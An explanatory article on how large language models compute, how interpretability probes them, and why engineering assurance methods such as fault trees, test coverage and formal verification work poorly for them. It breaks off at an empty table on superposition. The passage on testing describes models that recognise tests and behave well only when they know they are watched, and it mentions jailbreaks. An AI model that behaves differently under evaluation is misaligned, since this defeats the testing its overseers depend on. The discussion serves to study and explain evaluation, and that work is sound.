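# Why large language models are harder to analyse than simple engineered products, and what interpretability can explain

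## How a language model produces its output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the passage so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one piece, adds it to the passage and starts again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the agents that write software. What a model computes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. V4-Pro, a large current model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

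Interpretability is the study of how large language models turn input into output, in terms that people can understand and use. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every parameter and record every intermediate number, and each operation is simple arithmetic. But Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in 2023 that it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but did not understand why those operations result in the behaviour people see.

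### From text to tokens

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A separate program first splits the text into tokens. For example, it might keep "eat" whole but split "eating" into "eat" and "ing" (*How Different Tokenization Algorithms Impact LLMs and Transformer Models*, 2025).

Developers usually build the list with byte-pair encoding, which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes as the de facto standard. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses the string "abcababc" as an example. The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing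 it with "e" gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the list has grown from three entries to five. On a real body of text, most of the common words end up as single tokens. DeepSeek-V4 has a list of about 128,000 tokens.

Each token on the list has its own row of numbers, which the model looks up whenever the token occurs. In V4-Pro, each row has 7,168 numbers. These numbers are parameters too, so training sets them, and nobody has decided that, for example, the twelfth number should mean "is a city".

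### Layers, attention heads and neurons

The row of numbers is the starting value of a running total, which the model passes through a stack of layers (61 in V4-Pro). Each layer takes the current numbers for each token, computes something from them and adds the result to the total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries whatever one layer passes to a later one. A layer's contribution stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

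A layer has two steps, attention and feed-forward. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole update in one line:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The line omits some details, among them a rescaling of the numbers and the way the model registers word order.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel (128 in V4-Pro), and each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token and what to copy from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head that uses the output of an earlier layer can match the second "Aunt" to the first and copy the word that followed it, which gives "Sally" a higher score as the next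 word.

The feed-forward step consists of neurons and processes each token separately. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the token's state by its input weights and adds up the products. If the sum passes a threshold, the neuron fires and adds a fixed pattern, its output weights, to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fired, which is called its activation. More generally, an activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a particular text, so activations change from one text to the next while parameters stay the same.

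*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the neurons in an ordinary model by multiplying the number of layers by the number of neurons in each. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million in total, and 5,120 attention heads. V4-Pro divides the neurons in each layer into 385 groups of 3,072, for a total of about 72 million. It uses seven groups per layer for each token, or about 1.3 million neurons.

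### One neuron worked by hand

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers instead of 7,168, and the text so far is "The Colosseum is in". At the last token, the stream is (2, 1, 0). One neuron has input weights (1, 1, −1), a threshold of 1, and output weights (0, −0.5, 1).

1. Multiply the state by the input weights and add up: 2×1 + 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 3.
2. Subtract the threshold: 3 − 1 = 2. The activation is 2. Had the result been zero or less, the neuron would have added nothing.
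3. Scale the output weights by the activation: 2 × (0, −0.5, 1) = (0, −1, 2).
4. Add this to the state: (2, 1, 0) + (0, −1, 2) = (2, 0, 2).

Assume that no later layer changes anything. The model now scores each candidate word by multiplying the final state by that word's own list of numbers and adding up. Let the list for "Rome" be (1, 0, 1) and the list for "Paris" (1, 1, 0). A standard formula then turns scores into probabilities: raise the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divide by the total. With only these two words in the vocabulary, the results are:

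| | Final state | Score of "Rome" | Score of "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| Neuron fires | (2, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 88% |

On another text, with a state of (0, 1, 1), the sum in step 1 would be 0 and the neuron would stay silent.

The neuron's weights don't identify Rome by themselves. The neuron raises the score of "Rome" because its output weights line up with that word's list, but only on texts whose states line up with its input weights. To learn what a real neuron does, someone has to find the texts that make it fire. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did this for 160 neurons in a 16-layer model. For each neuron, they collected the 25 text openings that made it fire most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these openings and found at least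 one for every neuron. Neuron 2,546 of layer 6, for instance, fired on military text that ended in "base" or "bases".

The same experiments show that a single neuron determines little of a layer's output. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

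Current models are more complicated in two ways. First, each neuron in models such as Llama and Gemma has two sets of input weights, where the toy neuron has one (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The model applies a nonlinear function to one of the two results and then multiplies them together, so a neuron can subtract its output pattern as well as add it. Second, DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel residual streams and mixes them at every step, so the state is no longer a plain running sum. Researchers can still record this state. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) follows the four streams through the smaller V4-Flash model at 86 points, two for each of its 43 layers.

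Once it has the probabilities, the program either takes the most likely token or uses the probabilities to draw one at random. The random draw is why the same question can get different answers. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it produces that reasoning the same way, one token at a time.

### Where the parameters come from

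Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers don't know how to choose good parameters in advance, so they start with random ones. The model gets a snippet of text and predicts the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other text.

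A second stage of training turns this predictor of text into something people can use. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, using selected examples and then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, an automatic test supplies the score. For other tasks, developers have traditionally trained a second model on human ratings to score the attempts. DeepSeek instead had the model itself grade attempts against written criteria, guided by a small number of human judgements. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs.

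Nobody assigns a function to any neuron at either stage. Neuron 2,546 of layer 6, for example, came to respond to military bases through the nudges, because the result predicted text well. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Parts of the training process are also worked out by trial and error. DeepSeek's engineers found two techniques that kept the training of V4 stable, but they say there is still no full theoretical explanation of why these work.

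### Three questions in "why did it say that?"

The question "Why did the model answer 'Rome'?" could mean three things. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a separate line of research studies each one.

The person may want to know which parts of the prompt mattered. The simplest test is to delete or replace words and see how the probability of "Rome" changes. Replacing "Colosseum" should change it a lot. Testing one word at a time misses words that matter only in combination, and methods that test combinations need far more computation.

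The question may instead be which computation ran inside the model, that is, which attention heads moved information about the Colosseum to the last token and which neurons raised the score of "Rome".

Asking why a model produced an output may also mean asking which training texts gave it the parameters that do so. The direct test is to remove a document from the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every document is impractical for a large model, so researchers use the way each text shifts the parameters to estimate what removing it would do.

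Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the output depended on the word "Colosseum", the model may have retrieved a stored fact about the building, or it may have reacted to an Italian-looking word in a sentence about places. We cannot determine which happened by deleting words from this one prompt.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computation. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Sharkey and colleagues say that much of the earlier work was about why a model made one particular decision, whereas mechanistic work is about how a model solves a whole class of problems. For them, understanding means being able to use knowledge of the mechanism to predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. A plausible explanation of past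 outputs is not enough to meet this standard.

### Ablation and patching

The basic way to experiment on a model's internals is to change an activation and see how the output changes. Ablation switches a component off. In the worked example, setting the neuron's activation to zero returns the state to (2, 1, 0), and "Paris" wins. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning inside a model, and that substituting the component's average activation over many texts is slightly more principled. If the example neuron's average were 0.5, substituting it would change the state to (2, 0.75, 0.5), and "Paris" would lead by 0.25 instead of 1.

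Ablation is also blunt. A component may matter because the sentence is in English, because it states a location, or because it concerns the Colosseum, and switching the component off does not show which. Patching separates these by comparing two runs:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
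3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for the other components.

A component that changes the output carries information about the landmark. To find the components that carry information about the language, the experimenter would instead use the saved activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro".

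Copying an activation from a run on a prompt that works into a run on an altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The tests can give different results when two components are involved. If the answer needs both, restoring only one doesn't recover it, but breaking either one ruins it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and breaking only one leaves it intact.

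Such redundancy occurs in real models. Researchers have switched off an important attention head and found that a backup head, normally idle on that task, took over. In one case, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a simple ablation would have made the original head look much less important than it was. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by changing one part of the model, even when they have strong evidence that the concept sits in another. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompt the experimenter tried.

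### Access to the weights and access to the outputs

Ablation and patching require the model's internals, but many people who want to examine a model can see only its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several degrees of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send in prompts and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights and activations, and the right to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers documents, source code and training data, and the question about training depends on it. The developer can run the auditor's experiments through an interface, so the auditor does not need a copy of the weights.

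Other writers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, includes the training data in white-box access and uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions. It describes the typical white-box investigator as the developer and the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or response team.

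Tests on outputs have the advantage of examining the system as it behaves in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for that reason that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs. According to Casper and colleagues, however, there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors must guess which ones are relevant, and they miss failures that the usual tests do not provoke. DeepSeek has published the weights of V4, so anyone with enough hardware can ablate its neurons. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, only the company and the people it admits can do this.

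## What engineers can show about a simple product, and where this fails for a language model

A pressure vessel is a closed tank of gas or steam that can burst if the pressure gets too high. Suppose a controller keeps the pressure in range and, if it fails, either of two relief valves can let out enough gas on its own. Before the vessel goes into service, an engineer writes down what it must do, lists its parts and the ways each can fail, works out the conditions it will face, checks that some part fulfils each requirement, and tests the result. The developer of a language model can try the same steps, but several of them fail because nobody has assigned functions to the model's parts.

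### Writing the specification

The specification for the vessel can be as short as "the pressure must stay below 10 bar", and anyone with a gauge can check it. Specifications for software are longer but serve the same purpose. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain that software faults are there from the start, since software does not wear out as hardware does. A program either meets its specification or does not, but whether a fault shows depends on the inputs.

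Developers of language models write rules too, but a rule such as "do not help anyone make a poison" cannot be applied as exactly as the limit of 10 bar. A toxicology student and a poisoner may send the same question, and two careful readers may disagree about whether the answer revealed too much. Narrow tasks can have exact specifications that ordinary software can check, but much of what people ask of a chatbot cannot be checked this way. For example, if the output must be a valid date, or a program that passes a fixed set of tests, software can test each output and reject the bad ones, however the model produced them.

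In ordinary software, the specification also guides the people who write the code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of a video game character who says a line of dialogue because a person programmed it. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at that level of detail why it uses certain words rather than others. Its developers designed only the training process, so even if a complete written specification existed, the model would not have been built from it.

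### Listing the parts and drawing a fault tree

In failure modes and effects analysis, the engineer lists a product's parts, asks how each one can fail, and works out what would follow. A relief valve, for example, can stick shut, stick open or leak. If it sticks shut, the vessel loses some of its protection, and if it sticks open, gas escapes.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting from an unwanted event and branching down to the failures that could cause it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* calls this a deductive method. According to PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, a software vendor's help page, analysts use the tree to find the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the unwanted one. They can also calculate how likely the unwanted event is if they have probabilities for the events below it.

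For the pressure vessel, the unwanted event is overpressure, which happens if the controller fails and both valves stick shut. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller fails 0.01 times a year, that each valve has a 0.01 probability of being stuck when needed, and that 10 per cent of valve failures have a cause that affects both valves, such as dirt in a common pipe.

1. Both valves stick from a shared cause with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
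2. Each valve sticks for a reason of its own with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Both do so at once with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
3. Adding these gives a probability of about 0.00108 that both valves stick.
4. Multiplying by 0.01 controller failures a year gives about 0.0000108 overpressure events a year, or one in about 93,000 years.

An engineer who ignored shared causes would multiply 0.01 by 0.01 and predict one event in a million years. Engineers can also use the tree to compare design changes. Adding a third valve of the same kind, exposed to the same dirt, would lower the probability that all the valves fail only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. Moving one valve to a separate pipe would lower it much more.

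Engineers were slow to adopt such calculations. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from making more. NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic assessment after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

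It is hard to say what belongs at the bottom of such a tree for a language model. "The valve sticks shut" describes a failure because the valve's job is to open. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 72 million neurons, and no document specifies what any of them should do. If a neuron does not activate on a certain text, nobody can tell whether it has failed. The model can also give a false answer when no part is broken and the hardware has carried out every multiplication correctly.

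Researchers can try to discover what a model's parts do after training, as Geva and colleagues did for 160 neurons. But to build a fault tree, an analyst also needs to know how each part can fail, how often each failure occurs, and which parts fail together. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, seemingly arbitrarily, and that some models contain many separate clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. An analyst might therefore need a different tree for each way of wording a question. The tree could also change during the analysis, because other components sometimes take over the work of one that a researcher switches off, whereas a relief valve keeps the same function when a controller fails.

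A developer can still draw a tree that treats the whole model as a single part. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100 harmful answers. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets through once in 100,000 dangerous requests. But a request in an obscure code might make both fail. If 10 per cent of the harmful answers are in a form that the filter always misses, and it misses 1 in 100 of the rest, a harmful answer gets through about once in 9,200 dangerous requests. This is the same kind of calculation as for the valves. The numbers have to come from tests of the whole model, because nobody can work them out by analysing its parts.

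### Counting the possible inputs

An interlock is a device that lets a machine start only when its switches are in the right positions. With 10 switches, each on or off, it has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. A technician who tries one state a second can check them all in about 17 minutes.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens is a page or two of text. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 choices for each position, so there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of that length. A computer that checked a billion prompts a second would check about 3 × 10^16 in a year. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position, there would still be 10^1,000 prompts.

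Engineers can check a simple program even when it has too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs. Engineers divide these pairs into groups that the program handles alike, such as pairs whose sum fits in the available space and pairs whose sum does not, and test a few from each group and some at the boundaries. They can do this because they can read the code and see that it has no special case for, say, the number 4,817.

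Nobody can give a similar reason for grouping the inputs of a language model. The model may process two prompts differently even if they look alike to a person. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex*, a paper on proving properties of neural networks, that networks can react in unexpected and incorrect ways to even slight changes in their inputs.

### Tracing requirements to parts

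Airliner software follows a standard called DO-178C. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document, this structural coverage analysis is intended to measure how complete the requirements-based tests are and to help show that the software has no unintended function. If a block of code never runs during the tests, either a requirement or a test is missing, or the block does something nobody asked for. The analysis can also cover machine code that a compiler adds and that matches no line of the source. LDRA, which sells testing tools, advises that a few more requirements-based tests are typically enough to verify such code.

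For software whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing, engineers must meet a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA requires 100 per cent MC/DC coverage for its safety-critical software and lists similar standards for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. Suppose that a program opens a vent if the pressure is high and either the operator has pressed a button or the system is in automatic mode. Four tests are enough:

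| Pressure high | Button pressed | Automatic mode | Vent opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in the pressure, so the pressure must have changed the outcome. The same comparison works for the button (top and third rows) and for automatic mode (bottom two rows). Trying every combination would take eight tests. For a decision with ten conditions, the smallest possible set has 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

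A developer could measure code coverage for the program that runs a language model, but the result would mean little. The program is short compared with the parameters, and it does much the same multiplications and additions for every prompt, so a handful of prompts would run nearly all of it. How the model responds to a question about poison depends on the parameters, which code coverage does not measure.

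The developer could measure test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Varied texts might activate most of the neurons, but a harmful response to a rare phrase could use the same neurons as ordinary answers, in a combination that never occurred in testing. And if a neuron never activated, nobody could look up the requirement it was meant to serve. Neuron coverage therefore cannot show that the model has no unintended function.

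Engineers also use tracing to make repairs. They follow a failure back to a line of code, change it, and retest whatever depends on it. The developer of a language model often responds to a failure with more training, which can change parameters that the model uses for many other tasks. Without a record of which tasks depend on which parameters, nobody can tell which earlier test results are still valid.

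### What a clean run of tests proves

Testing does not require any knowledge of the parts. Suppose that each test has the same unknown probability *p* of failing and that the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, an expression that Butler and Finelli also use. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, ask when this chance falls to 5 per cent:

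1. Set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take the natural logarithm of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3.
4. Therefore *p* is about 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For example, 300 clean tests give a bound of 1 per cent, and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that bound, a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

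The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 342 years. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

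They also examined ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions produce. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers can make the same mistakes, just as two valves can be exposed to the same dirt.

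Language models have one advantage here, because developers can run many tests quickly. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a popular chatbot has to act constantly. Suppose a model passes a million tests without a failure and then answers a billion requests a day. The upper bound on its failure rate is three per million requests, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

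Someone also has to decide whether each answer was acceptable. Butler and Finelli observe that this often makes a test take much longer than the program's own running time. For a language model, the grader is a person or another model, and either can be wrong. If the grader misses half of the failures, a clean run bounds only the failures that the grader would have caught, so the bound on all failures doubles to 6/*n*.

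### Why the tests must resemble use

The 3/*n* rule bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input that the testers used. Engineers who test the life of a product therefore run it under actual operating conditions. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests in English, but 10 per cent of its users write in other languages. The bound of 0.1 per cent applies only to English. The model could fail on every request in another language without any change in the test results. Its failure rate in use would then be 10 per cent, a hundred times the bound.

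Copying the conditions of use is harder still when some users are looking for failures. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Amodei writes that a huge number of jailbreaks are possible and that the only way to find one is by experiment. Tests on past ordinary traffic put no bound on how often the model will fail when people are searching for a jailbreak.

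The bound is weaker still if the model can tell tests from ordinary use, as some current models sometimes can. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 out of 3,000 tests then give information about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. Testers can't make this correction unless they know how often the model recognises a test. Amodei compares looking for deceit through a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but is not reliable.

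### Aircraft networks that engineers could verify

Some neural networks are small enough for engineers to prove things about them. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

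Nobody assigned functions to these 300 neurons either. But the inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, and engineers can write requirements for the outputs as inequalities. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a network could give a bad answer for an input between the tested ones. Even if every encounter had gone well, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of two failures per million.

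A proof covers all of those points at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as showing that no input in a chosen set produces an unsafe output. The neuron from the earlier "Rome" or "Paris" example shows how. Its input weights were (1, 1, −1), its threshold was 1, and it added (0, −0.5, 1) to the state for each unit of activation. The state was (2, 1, 0). Suppose each number in the state can be up to 0.1 higher or lower.

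1. The lowest possible activation is 1.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 1 = 1.7, and the highest is 2.1 + 1.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 2.3. The neuron therefore fires for every state in the range.
2. The lead of "Rome" over "Paris" is the third number in the state, minus the second, plus 1.5 times the activation.
3. In the worst case for each term, the lead is −0.1 − 1.1 + 1.5 × 1.7 = 1.35.

The lead is always positive, so "Rome" wins for all of the infinitely many states. The calculation slightly underestimates the minimum lead, which is actually 1.75, because it combines the worst value of each term even though no single state produces them all. In a deep network, this kind of error can build up from layer to layer until the calculation can no longer prove a true statement.

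If the numbers in the state could vary by 1 instead of 0.1, the neuron would fire for some states and not for others, and the verifier might have to treat the two cases separately. With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their program, Reluplex, splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to. Splitting about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to determine whether all the others fire.

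For example, they used this method to prove that none of the 42 networks they checked ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. For a requirement about distant, slower aircraft, they completed proofs for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slower. The program found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. So the requirement was wrong, and proving that a network met it would not have revealed the mistake.

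### How large a network can a verifier handle?

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. For each query, a tool must either prove that a property holds or find an input that violates it. Three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 and found violations for 47. The results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, show that size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify:

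| Network | Parameters | Property | Queries settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Advice meets safety requirements | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image keep the same label | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to pixels of given images keep the same label | 18 of 18 |

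The result for VGGNet-16 covers 18 queries about particular images. It does not show that the network recognises cats in general, and nobody has written that requirement as an inequality. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 11,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16.

The vision transformers are closer to language models in design because they also use attention heads. Their designers deliberately kept them small for the contest, with two or three layers and three attention heads, whereas V4-Pro has 61 layers with 128 heads each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result deserves some caution because the designers had removed most of the images with known violations, which makes the set a poor test of whether a tool wrongly reports proofs. On other networks in the contest, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.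 Verifiers, like other software, have faults, and even α,β-CROWN had one such result.

The text classifier is the example closest to language. One version is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier, a small network, then labels the list. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings, converted them into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs cover only the small network, and they do not apply if the language model turns an unexpected wording into numbers outside the box.

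Verifying a whole language model would raise the same problem on a larger scale. For an image, "every slightly altered version" is a simple range of pixel values. Text has no such simple range, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with the same meaning may share almost no words. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the best verifiers usually handle large networks by giving up completeness, which means that everything they prove is true but they may fail to prove other true statements. Some researchers hope to prove more by first working out a model's mechanisms.

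### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Nobody understands every detail of an airliner or a large operating system either, and doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers only partly know how it works. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of software reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but a footnote in his essay lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as things people understand in principle but not in detail.

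Much of this objection is right. The 3/*n* rule applies to every product, and Butler and Finelli's argument was about ordinary software. Ordinary programs can also have vague requirements, more inputs than anyone could try, and attackers who look for weaknesses, but language models have these problems to a greater degree.

Language models differ in kind from engineered products because nobody assigned functions to their neurons. Knowledge of an operating system is spread over many people and documents, but someone wrote each part for a purpose, and engineers can read the parts they need to understand. Nobody started with such knowledge of a language model's neurons, so researchers have to discover it by experiment. Programs written by AI are a less clear case. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, was developed over two months with the coding tool Claude Code, and its developers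 may not have read every line. But engineers can still read, trace and test its source code in the usual way.

A language model can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a valve or a drug cannot do at all. A programmer can write software that detects a test, but a reviewer may find the code that does so. In a language model, the ability can arise from training without anyone intending it or knowing where to look for it.

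Medicines are the best comparison for the objection. Nobody designed the human body, so it has no list of parts with assigned functions, and regulators rely heavily on trials. The trials are informative because they test a fixed substance at a stated dose for a stated condition, on patients who resemble those who will take it later. A general chatbot has no equivalent of a stated condition, and its developer may replace it within months. Unlike patients, all copies of a model are identical in their parameters, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. In fault-tree terms, nearly all of the failures have a shared cause, which is true of copies of any program.

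Developers can reduce some of these differences by limiting a model's use. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to sort referral letters among twelve departments and does not change it. The hospital can write a specification, test the model on recent letters that resemble next month's, and use the 3/*n* rule to bound the error rate. But if the model sends a letter to the wrong department, the hospital still has no way to trace the mistake to a faulty part.

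## The view that a model can be taken apart into learned features and circuits

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, and the company's interpretability team believe that training gives a language model parts with identifiable functions, even though nobody assigned functions to its neurons. In their view, the basic parts are features, which are usually directions in the model's activations rather than single neurons, and connected features form circuits that carry out computations. If they are right, researchers could identify some of a trained model's parts and what each one does, as an engineer can from the start with a relief valve.

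*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares studying a language model to biology. A simple training algorithm produces intricate mechanisms, much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. Biologists could study organisms in detail only once they had tools such as the microscope. The comparison is loose, because a cell is well defined and the team's notion of a feature is still "fuzzy".

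### How five features fit into two numbers

The team's main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

recovered features = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how active each feature is. W gives each feature a direction in two-dimensional space and adds up the directions of the active ones. Wᵀ measures how far the sum points in each feature's direction, b shifts the five results, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

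When every feature was always active, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and placed them 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

Directions that are not at right angles overlap. For arrows of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two corners apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the five measurements are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and nothing for the others. The same calculation for pairs of features gives:

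| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
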